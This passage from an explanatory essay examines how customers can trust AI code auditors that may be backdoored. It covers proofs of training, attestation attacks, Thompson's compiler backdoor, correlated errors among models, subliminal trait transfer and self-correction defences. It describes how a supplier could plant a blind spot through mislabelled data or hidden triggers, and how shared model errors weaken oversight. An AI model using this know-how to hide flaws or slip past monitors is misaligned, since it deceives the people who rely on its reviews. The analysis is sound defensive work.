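A zero-knowledge proof avoids both weaknesses. It is a short piece of data which shows that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs, so a company could prove how it trained an auditor and keep its data and weights secret. However, producing the proof is slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports a proving time of about 15 minutes for each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove. Checking the finished proof took about an eighth of a second. Faster methods may well make this practical for small auditors, but auditors based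 on large language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters.

The third approach relies on hardware. Some processors contain a private key installed by the manufacturer. The processor hashes the software it loads and uses the key to sign a statement of what it is running, which is called attestation. In principle, it could attest that a particular training program produced particular weights from particular data, identifying each by its hash. Attestation takes far less computation than a mathematical proof. It could also show customers who use an auditor over the internet, and so have no file to hash, that the supplier's server is running the version an inspector approved.

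Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported attestation for several years, but recent attacks have weakened the case for relying on it. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe how they extracted attestation keys from current Intel processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. With those keys, they could forge statements about what a machine was running, even if it used Nvidia's protected chips.

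The attack requires physical access to the computer, and the chip makers do not claim that their products prevent such attacks. Attestation can therefore still protect a supplier against a remote intruder, but it gives a customer much less protection against the supplier, who owns the machines and can open them.

### Honest random numbers

Even a perfect proof of training would not exclude the white-box backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed in 2022, because their saboteur changes only the random numbers. They describe three remedies, each of which adds the random numbers to what the customer can verify:

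1. **The client supplies them.** The trainer receives the random numbers together with the data and must prove that it used them.
2. **The trainer proves that it sampled them properly.** One simple way would be to derive them all from a public seed, as the designers of Dual EC could have done with *Q*.
3. **Several parties generate them jointly.** The result is safe if at least one of the parties is honest.

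Parties who don't trust each other can generate a random number jointly. Each party picks a long random number and publishes its hash, which commits them to the number without revealing it. Once all the hashes are published, the parties reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes and add them together, discarding any digits beyond an agreed length. Nobody can change their own number after seeing the others, so a single honest contribution makes the total random. The parties must agree in advance on what happens if somebody refuses to reveal their number, because the last party to reveal can work out the total first and back out if they dislike it.

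The first remedy suits a bank that commissions its own auditor. It is less useful for an auditor with thousands of customers, because the other customers would have to trust whoever supplied the numbers. Joint generation would serve them better, with customers or independent bodies choosing some of the parties.

These remedies should also stop the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues described in 2026, because the saboteur can plant it only by generating the network's random first layer. Even unlimited computing power could barely detect this backdoor in the finished weights, but provenance could rule it out. This is a strong argument for recording how a model is made as it is being made.

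Goldwasser and colleagues caution that proving training was honest takes considerably more work than the training itself, though they hope better methods will reduce this. The more serious caveat, in their view, is that their remedies assume the client already knows which training method it wants and is only renting computing power. If the trainer also supplies the expertise, there is no agreed method to check against, and they leave that case to future research.

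Most customers for AI auditors are in that harder position. They buy an auditor because the supplier knows how to build one, and the supplier chooses the examples, the labels and the definition of a flaw. A proof that the supplier followed its own method would not show whether the method was designed to leave something out.

### Proposals for government

Banerjee and Aarne use "integrity" to mean an AI system's freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. They argue that integrity has received less attention than preventing model theft or keeping services online. Outages cost a company money immediately, whereas a hidden change may cost it nothing until somebody discovers it.

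They recommend four kinds of defence: securing the systems on which companies build models, auditing training data, examining finished models, and monitoring models in use. In their view, all four are still badly underdeveloped in 2026 and the market won't pay for enough of the research. They therefore want the US government to do four things:

- Organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies' systems and private specialists try to poison leading models.
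- Have NIST write voluntary, detailed guidance on protecting AI systems throughout their development.
- Set up a centre, through the Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and security agencies can share information about threats.
- Recruit three programme managers for new research programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems.

The exercises seem especially useful because they would produce evidence about poisoning under realistic conditions, where developers do not know what the attackers have changed. The information centre might have shortened both of this year's attacks. Trivy's maintainers knew about the first theft almost three weeks before the intruders returned, and the attack on Cursor used a supplier's exposed key.

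The first two proposals also give important roles to the intelligence agencies and NIST, whose cooperation produced Dual EC. An agency that tests a company's defences learns where they are weak. Few other organisations have comparable skills, so this risk isn't a reason to reject the proposals, but outside experts should be able to examine the methods and results wherever possible. NIST's reforms after 2013 would be a sensible minimum.

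Banerjee and Aarne's main list of attackers consists of foreign states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups. It has no separate entry for a company that deliberately weakens its own product. Better access controls and tamper-proof logs would do little against such a company, which would own the logs and decide who has access.

### When the maker is dishonest

A supplier could try to make its auditor miss one type of mistake in password-checking code by labelling every example of that mistake as sound in the training data. If the supplier then trains the model by a published method, using jointly generated random numbers, and signs the result, every record will be accurate and every check of the file's origin will succeed.

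The records would still make sabotage riskier for the supplier. The supplier has committed to a dataset that contains the false labels, and an inspector with access to the data and enough expertise could find them. If the supplier leaves the data out of the record, the inspector can see the gap and ask about it. A customer who discovers the blind spot years later will also know which company trained the auditor and on what data. That makes sabotage harder to deny, though the supplier can still say that whoever labelled the examples made an honest mistake.

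None of this shows what the maker intended. Dual EC was sabotage by a known author, and its users could confirm that they had the exact constants *P* and *Q* from the official standard. A valid signature from NIST would only have confirmed that they had an accurate copy of the compromised constants.

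## Comparing several independent auditors

Records of where an auditor came from can't expose a dishonest maker, but a second auditor from a different maker might. Programmers have faced this problem with compilers, the programs that turn human-readable source code into files a computer can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler backdoor that nobody could find by reading source code. Programmers eventually addressed this by checking the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler.

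### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how he altered a C compiler to recognise the source code of the Unix login program and, while compiling it, add a password that he knew. He could then log in as any user. The login program's source looked clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the alteration.

Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which detected when the compiler was compiling its own source code and inserted both alterations into the new executable. He compiled this version once, installed it, and removed the alterations from the source. Both programs then had clean source code, but every compiler built from clean source with the installed one still contained the backdoor.

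Ken Thompson concluded in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of reading source code would protect you. Reproducible builds don't reveal the problem either if every builder uses the same corrupted compiler.

Thompson also tried the attack on real users, though the compiler never left his organisation. Wheeler writes in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time somebody recompiled it. The users noticed this and experimented until they broke the part that copied itself, but Thompson was not sure they ever understood what they had found.

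### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler developed the defence in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, from an idea that he credits to the programmer Henry Spencer. Suppose a tester suspects compiler A. The tester has A's source code, and also the source code of its parent, the compiler that supposedly built A. The tester then finds an unrelated compiler, T, and follows three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source with T. The result is a new compiler, which we can call stage 1.
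2. Compile A's source with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with the executable of A, bit by bit.

Stage 1 and the original parent are different files because different compilers produced them. But they come from the same source code, so they should behave the same way. For example, two C compilers will translate a program that adds 2 and 2 into different machine code, but both versions will print 4. Likewise, stage 1 and the parent should produce identical output when they compile A's source, so stage 2 should be identical to A.

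If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T doesn't, stage 1 will be clean. It will then translate A's source faithfully, and the clean stage 2 won't match A. Many compilers are their own parents, meaning their makers compile the same source twice. For these compilers, the tester needs only one set of source code.

Wheeler gives a formal proof that a match shows that A's executable corresponds to its source code. The proof relies on several assumptions:

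- T, the computers involved and the program that compares the files contain nothing that would corrupt this particular test.
- T can compile the parent's source correctly.
- The parent compiler is deterministic, which means that it always produces the same output from the same input.

A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. Wheeler mentions a Microsoft compiler that users discovered in 2016 was quietly adding usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled. His method would not normally detect a feature like that. A mismatch shows only that at least one assumption is false, and the reason may be innocent, such as the supplier keeping poor records of how it built the compiler.

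T can be slow, lack features, or even be malicious, as long as it does not interfere with this test. An attacker has to corrupt both A and T to escape detection, and the defender can choose T after the attack.

Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted compiler. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a safe starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system, later applied it with three versions of GCC on three Linux-based systems, and all the results were identical. Wheeler praised the work but thought it raised confidence only to a limited extent, because the three systems shared so many components.

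### Why auditors can't be compared exactly

Wheeler's method works because the source code determines what a compiler should produce. Nothing determines an AI auditor's verdicts as precisely. Repeating its training rarely gives identical weights, and another supplier's auditor will have learned from different examples, so there is no reason to expect the two auditors to agree on every piece of code.

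Auditors disagree even when they have not been deliberately weakened. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) observes that models with similar overall performance often reach different verdicts on the same code. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tested auditors on 40 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities, and notes that the same model with the same prompt can find a different share of them on each run.

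Suppose two honest auditors each miss 10 per cent of flaws, and their misses are unrelated. Out of every 100 flaws, each will on average miss 9 that the other finds, so they will disagree on 18. A customer who treated each disagreement as sabotage would often accuse honest suppliers.

Disagreement between auditors is still evidence of sabotage. If the second auditor reports a flaw that the first missed, and a person confirms it, an honest first auditor had a 10 per cent chance of missing it, whereas an auditor blinded to that kind of flaw was certain to miss it. The miss therefore multiplies the odds of sabotage by ten, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

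Comparing auditors also works against secret triggers, even if nobody knows what the trigger is. Tests with planted flaws rarely expose these triggers. A trigger makes the weakened auditor fail to report a flaw, but it should have no effect on an auditor that the saboteur never touched, which still has its usual chance of finding the flaw.

### Rules for combining verdicts

The benefit of a second auditor depends on how often both miss the same flaw. If each misses a share *p* of flaws, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

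share missed by both = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The correlation between two auditors' misses is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the auditors miss exactly the same flaws. If each auditor misses 10 per cent of flaws (*p* = 0.1), both miss 1 per cent at a correlation of 0 and 5.5 per cent (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) at a correlation of 0.5. The increase in correlation reduces the share of the first auditor's misses that the second catches from 90 to 45 per cent.

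A customer with several auditors must also decide how many of them have to report a flaw before anyone acts on it. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes this as a threshold, *T*. If *T* is 1, a single warning is enough, and if *T* equals the number of auditors, they must all agree. The table shows the results for three auditors that make errors independently, each missing 10 per cent of flaws and raising false alarms on 5 per cent of sound code. The third column assumes that a saboteur has made one of the three miss every flaw of the kind in question.

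| Auditors that must report a flaw | Flaws missed, all honest | Flaws missed, one blinded | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 1% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 19% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 100% | 0.01% |

If none of the three auditors is sabotaged, a majority vote produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single auditor. Sabotaging one auditor raises the miss rate from 2.8 to 19 per cent, because both of the others must then find the flaw. If all three must agree before a flaw is reported, the sabotaged auditor can block the report by itself.

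Acting on any warning gives the best protection against sabotage, but it is expensive. In the earlier example of 10,000 changes, 100 of them flawed, one auditor would find 90 flaws and raise 495 false alarms. Three auditors would find nearly all 100 but raise about 1,412 false alarms, so each additional flaw would cost roughly 93 additional false alarms. (If the auditors tend to raise false alarms on the same code, the total will be lower.)

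*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* recommends a low threshold where finding flaws matters most, and a high one for critical systems that need almost no false alarms. This is reasonable for unintentional errors, but saboteurs have the most to gain from critical systems, and a high threshold makes sabotage easier.

### Separately written programs

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable in a similar way. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail together is tiny.

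*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, which were different for each student.

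The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, they would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

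Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since those that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. The faults coincided because the students found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they copied each other.

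Supporters of N-version programming objected that a more disciplined development process would keep failures independent, and cited experiments of their own. Knight and Leveson had warned that their result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that the method could be less reliable than it would be if failures were independent, not that it was useless.

The experiment doesn't undermine Wheeler's method, because two honest programmers are very unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident. For the same reason, two honest suppliers won't accidentally give their auditors the same secret trigger. But their auditors may well miss the same difficult flaws, and comparing them does little to protect code that contains those flaws.

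Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, applied the same idea to AI-written programs. Twelve language models solved 224 programming problems in five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved correctly from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible improvement.

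The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt style. Running one auditor several times with different instructions should therefore protect a customer less than using different models.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how several hundred models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent that random guessing would have produced. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

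Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. The two best auditors on the market may therefore be less independent of each other than two mediocre ones.

Company names are also an unreliable guide to independence. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

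These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from the correlation *ρ* in the formula above. An auditor that misses a flaw can give only one wrong answer, that the code is sound, so the important figure for auditors is how often both are wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much the errors of nine models overlapped when they judged the same 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On about half of these items, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction", so they seem to share a bias.

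The paper converts the correlation into an effective number of judges. For *k* judges,

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6 here.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better figure of 3.5 effective judges out of ten. Even a unanimous verdict from the ten provided only as much evidence as one from 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds (the starting points for random choices in training) did not eliminate the shared errors.

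A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer. A customer who acts on any auditor's warning can catch flaws that only one auditor notices, but has to pay people to sort out the false alarms.

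None of these measurements used security flaws, so the correlation between two code auditors could be higher or lower. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It examined why four AI code auditors had missed vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, and two causes explained 285 of the 307 misses. The auditors either didn't know what certain functions did, such as those that reserve or release memory, or didn't follow all the places and paths where a flaw could occur. Sharing a general weakness makes auditors more likely to miss the same flaws, though they may still miss different ones.

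### Models that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another. If both make the same mistake, the grader marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this favouritism extends to any model that makes similar mistakes, not just related ones. Nine models graded other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One grader, a large model from the Chinese Qwen family, judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger model from Meta's Llama family 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored higher, with 51 per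 cent correct against the small Qwen model's 41.

The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy. They also found, like Kim and colleagues, that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. A customer who asks a leading model to grade an auditor's reports could therefore get an overly favorable grade because both miss the same flaws.

Goel and colleagues build on an older measure of similarity that a customer could use with planted flaws. Two auditors that each find 90 per cent of flaws will agree on 82 per cent of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91 per cent, then

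similarity = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

This is the same as the correlation of 0.5 in the earlier example. Without the correction for chance, agreement on 91 per cent of flaws might look like proof that both auditors are good.

Showing that two auditors almost never miss the same flaw takes a lot of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish the independence of separately written programs when the required reliability is extremely high. By the rule of 3/*n* for a perfect score, a customer would have to plant 30,000 flaws to be 95 per cent confident that both auditors miss the same flaw less than once in 10,000, and each planted flaw would have to be found by at least one auditor.

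### Common data and common base models

Like Knight and Leveson's students, AI auditors may find the same parts of a problem hard. Their developers also train them on much of the same public code, so a type of flaw that programmers rarely discuss will be rare in every auditor's training data. A saboteur who poisons a popular collection of examples could weaken several auditors at once.

Many auditors also use the same base model, a general model that a developer trains further or connects to other tools. Two of the four auditors in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* were different products that searched for flaws in different ways, but both ran on GPT-5.4. If somebody had put a backdoor in that model, both auditors might have inherited it, and comparing their verdicts would have shown no disagreement.

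Customers should therefore ask which base model each auditor uses. A provenance record naming the base model and training data sources is useful.

### Traits passed on through another model's output

Developers often train a new model (the student) on text written by an existing model (the teacher), because this is cheaper than paying people to write examples. The student can pick up more from the teacher than the developers intended. In subliminal learning, which researchers first reported in 2025, the student acquires one of the teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

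*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a student model on the rest. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student sometimes says that it loves cats, even though a person inspecting its training data would have seen only numbers.

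Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to a model instead of all its weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. In one experiment, the student named wolves 50 per cent of the time when the test used the same instructions as the training, but only 13 per cent when it used none. Before training, the figure was 9 per cent.

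This doesn't settle how fragile the effect is in commercial models. The original experiments found it reliably in several of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. An auditor's supplier may also use the same instructions in training and in the finished product, and the trait was strongest when the two matched.

The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on the same million lists of numbers generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the training settings, and the Llama student in only a few per cent. The paper also cites research in which traits passed more easily between model families when the training data was ordinary language instead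 of numbers.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The paper identified the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a trait in one model, and found that it also helped predict the numbers written by a sibling model with the same trait. The pattern did not carry over between model families. Models from the same family seem to represent a trait similarly, so traces that have no effect on an unrelated model can still influence a sibling.

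Ordinary training data can also carry traits. *Imprinting* (2026) compared students that learned everyday tasks from two teachers, one more willing than the other to accept harm. The students also picked up some of their own teacher's attitude to harm. The two teachers would have chosen different words in only about 2 per cent of the places in their answers, and many of those words were as ordinary as "how".

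In these experiments, models passed on favourite animals and attitudes to harm, not blind spots for security flaws. But developers do train auditors on examples labelled by other models, and a labelling model that overlooks a kind of flaw will label examples of it as sound, so the error is explicit in the training data. Two suppliers who used the same labelling model could therefore give their auditors the same blind spot without knowing it, even with no subliminal effect.

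### Estimating what every auditor missed

The overlap between two auditors' reports can also be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have adapted it to inspections, with two reviewers in place of the two catches.

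Suppose one auditor finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws. If its 50 flaws are half of the total, there are about 100:

estimated total = (40 × 50) / 20 = 100

Suppose one independent auditor finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 of these are the same. Together they have found 70 different flaws out of an estimated 100 (40 × 50 ÷ 20), so about 30 remain. Before making this estimate, people have to remove false alarms and decide when two reports describe the same flaw, since mistakes in either step change the overlap.

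The estimate assumes that the auditors' misses are independent. If both tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the auditors again find 40 and 50, but 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 30, or about 67. The auditors have found 60 different flaws, so the customer would conclude that only 7 remain, when the real number is 40.

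Comparing language models' reports may underestimate the number of flaws in a file that has many, because the models tend to stop after reporting a few. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one large model found 91 per cent of the flaws in C files that contained one flaw, but only 39 per cent in files that contained nine. If two auditors both stop after the most obvious flaws, their close agreement will make it seem that the file has few others.

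A blind spot in only one auditor distorts the estimate less. Suppose 10 of the 100 flaws are of a kind that the first auditor has been altered to miss. It now finds 36 flaws instead of 40, and 18 of these are among the second auditor's 50. The estimate is 36 × 50 / 18, which is still 100. The estimate stays correct as long as the second auditor is equally good at finding every kind of flaw. The customer can sort the flaws by kind and see that the second auditor found about five of this kind and the first found none. An unaltered auditor that finds 40 per cent of flaws would miss all five about 8 per cent of the time, so the result would justify further tests but not an accusation.

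If both auditors have the same blind spot, the estimate doesn't reveal it. Suppose the program contains another 50 flaws that neither auditor can detect. The two lists are the same as in the first example, so the estimate is still 100, although the program has 150 flaws and 80 of them remain unfound.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports a similar limit. Nine human and AI passes through the same research literature together found 316 relevant papers, but the researchers point out that the overlap among the passes cannot show how many papers all of them missed. Seven papers turned up in only one pass, which was a human pass in every case. Searching for papers is different from searching for flaws, but this suggests that a customer who already has several AI auditors may learn more from adding one careful person than from adding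 another model.

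## Using an auditor without having to trust it

Comparing several auditors helps only if at least one is honest, and it doesn't reveal flaws they all miss. Another approach is to assume an auditor may be sabotaged and use its answers only in ways that sabotage can't affect. Computer scientists have known since about 1990 how to do this for some calculations. For code, it works when somebody can define exactly what counts as a flaw.

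### Program checking

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed the program checker, a small program that examines each answer a larger program gives and accepts or rejects it. The checker covers the input the customer cares about, whereas ordinary testing happens before use and covers only sample inputs. Using a checker requires no assumptions about how the larger program works or who wrote it.

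Some answers are easy to check. If a program finds that 91 is 7 × 13, the checker multiplies the two numbers. It is harder when the answer is that something doesn't exist. One of Blum and Kannan's examples concerns two diagrams, A and B, each made of dots joined by lines. The program has to decide whether they show the same network with the dots moved around. Suppose it answers that no rearrangement of A gives B. The checker then follows three steps:

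1. It secretly flips a coin to choose A or B, and shuffles the dots of the chosen diagram.
2. It asks the program whether the shuffled diagram shows the same network as A.
3. It rejects the original answer if the reply doesn't match the coin.

If A and B are different, a correct program passes every time. If they are the same, the shuffled diagram contains no clue about which one the checker chose, so even a malicious program can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

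The checker can catch a wrong answer this way because it can disguise a question without changing the right answer. But when it rejects an answer, the customer still doesn't have a correct one.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get correct answers from a faulty program, which they called self-correction. It is easiest to follow for a linear function, where *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*) for all *x* and *r*. Rearranging gives

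*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

A customer who wants *f*(*x*) can therefore pick a random number *r*, ask the program for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*) instead, and subtract.

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the program should multiply by 7 and keep the last two digits. A saboteur has made it give a wrong answer only for 42, which is 1 per cent of inputs. The right answer for 42 is 94, because 7 × 42 = 294. A customer who picks *r* = 15 submits 57 (42 + 15) and 15 instead of 42. The program returns 99 and 5, and 99 − 5 = 94.

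The customer gets a wrong answer only if one of the two questions is 42. That happens when *r* is 0 or 42, which is 2 per cent of the time.

The same limit applies to any input and any pattern of sabotage. The saboteur can choose *x* but not *r*, which is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers. Sums wrap around after 99, so the same is true of *x* + *r*. Each question therefore has a 1 per cent chance of using a bad input, and the chance that at least one does is at most 2 per cent.

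Repeating the procedure makes errors rarer still. If the customer tries three values of *r* and takes the majority answer, at least two tries must fail for the result to be wrong:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 0.1 per cent. With five tries, it is less than 0.01 per cent.

Random tests can miss a small blind spot, but if a program passes 300 of them without an error, the rule of 3/*n* gives 95 per cent confidence that it is wrong on less than 1 per cent of inputs. Self-correction extends that reliability to every input, including one the saboteur chose.

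The calculation assumes that the program answers each question separately. A program that stored both questions could subtract one from the other, identify 42 and still give a wrong answer. An auditor that runs on its supplier's server could easily store the questions it receives.

### Removing backdoors without finding them

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies self-correction to backdoors. Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2022 proofs that some backdoors are undetectable. The researchers compare their method to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them.

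One of their examples is a model that screens tax returns for fraud. The company that built it keeps a secret list of people whose returns always pass. The tax authority can judge the model only by its accuracy, which it finds to be 90 per cent.

The method guarantees a model that is accurate overall and behaves in essentially the same way whatever the supplier did. The new model will still get some tax returns wrong, but the supplier can't choose which ones.

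The method requires the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the customer can test with random examples. It also requires the true answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, which the customer usually has to take on trust. The customer only needs to query the model, so in principle the method also works for a model rented over the internet.

A global method produces a complete clean model. It applies when each input is a list of yes-or-no answers, written as 1 and −1, and all lists are equally likely. Any rule for such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products. For example, the majority of three answers *a*, *b* and *c* is

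½*a* + ½*b* + ½*c* − ½*abc*

The true answers must be close to a rule whose weights are all either zero or fairly large. Rules that depend on only a few of the answers qualify, as do shallow decision trees.

Suppose each input has 100 answers, the true rule is the majority of three of them, and a saboteur has changed the model's verdict on 1 per cent of inputs. There are 2^100 possible products, but the tampering can shift each product's weight by at most 0.02. The four products in the true rule therefore still have weights of at least 0.48 in absolute value.

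A known algorithm can find all the heavy products by querying the model, without trying all 2^100 products. The customer then discards the weights the model gives these products and estimates new ones from fresh, correctly labelled examples. The customer uses the model only to get a list of products worth measuring, and the saboteur can't keep the real ones off that list.

A customer with labelled examples could also ignore the supplied model and train a new one. But for some of these rules, theorists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn them from random examples alone, while the global method is efficient.

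A local method returns the clean answer for one input at a time. Here each input is a list of *n* measurements, and the inputs are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes. The true answers must be close to a linear function of the measurements or to a low-degree polynomial, which may also include terms such as squares.

Adding a random *r* to the input doesn't work here, because the sum can fall outside the region. The local method instead chooses two random points that lie on a straight line with the input. Each point, on its own, is as random as any ordinary input, so the model is probably right about both. The method then draws a line through the model's two answers and extends it to the input. If the model gives 8 at position 2 and 20 at position 6, the answer at position 10 should be 32, whatever the model gives there. The method repeats this with other points and takes the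 median.

| | Global method | Local method |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A complete clean model | A clean answer for one input |
| True answers must be close to | A rule whose weights are all zero or fairly large | A linear function or low-degree polynomial |
| Inputs must be | Yes-or-no answers, all combinations equally likely | Measurements spread evenly over a region |
| Fresh labelled examples | Needed | Not needed in the basic version |

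The local method takes little computation because the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of measurements. But extending a line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within *δ* of the clean one, the basic version needs a model that is accurate to within *δ*/(20*n*) on most inputs, where *n* is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, the model must be 2,000 times as accurate as the final answer. The saboteur can still push the answer anywhere within *δ* of the clean one. A refined version prevents them from pushing it consistently in one direction, provided that any errors in the true labels are benign.

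### Why this doesn't yet work for code

To correct an auditor with these methods, a customer would have to replace one program with several random programs whose verdicts together determine the verdict on the original. No public result shows how to do this when the question is whether code is flawed. A customer who learns that two other programs are sound generally learns nothing about a third, and changing a single character can make a sound program flawed.

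The methods also rely on knowing how the inputs are distributed. Real code isn't uniformly distributed, and a random string of characters is hardly ever a working program.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that any method of this kind needs some assumption about the data to work. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect models in real use. The approach may be more promising for auditors that classify simple numerical records, such as network traffic, than for those that read code.

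Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the attacker can choose the input. This suits auditing, because somebody who submits flawed code to an auditor can do the same. A related 2024 study by Paul Christiano and others lets the attacker design the function but draws the input at random.

### Adding noise or training further

Randomised smoothing is a less demanding defence. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common verdict. If a trigger consists of precise changes to a few digits, the noise will probably destroy it.

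In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed the defence of adding noise to a model's inputs to disable a trigger. It works if the customer knows a limit on how much the trigger changes the input and adds slightly more noise than that. But a saboteur who knows what noise to expect can prepare a trigger that still works despite it. Adding enough noise to disable that trigger could make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

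The 2024 paper gives another reason for the weakness. Smoothing queries the model only on inputs close to the suspicious one, and a saboteur can corrupt the model's answers on all of those with no noticeable effect on average accuracy. Self-correction queries the model on random inputs from the whole input space, so a saboteur would have to corrupt the answers on a large share of them, and ordinary tests would reveal that.

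For code, the closest equivalent to adding noise is probably rewriting the program without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables and deleting comments before the auditor sees it. Random changes would usually break the program. Rewriting takes little work and should disable a trigger that depends on a particular name or comment. As with smoothing, a trigger may survive if it depends on something the rewriting preserves.

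Training the auditor a little further is no more reliable a fix, because signature-based backdoors can survive it. Further training might remove some of the 2022 paper's white-box backdoors, since the paper leaves open whether they could be equally durable. But a customer would need a way to detect a backdoor to confirm that it was gone.

### Answers that come with evidence

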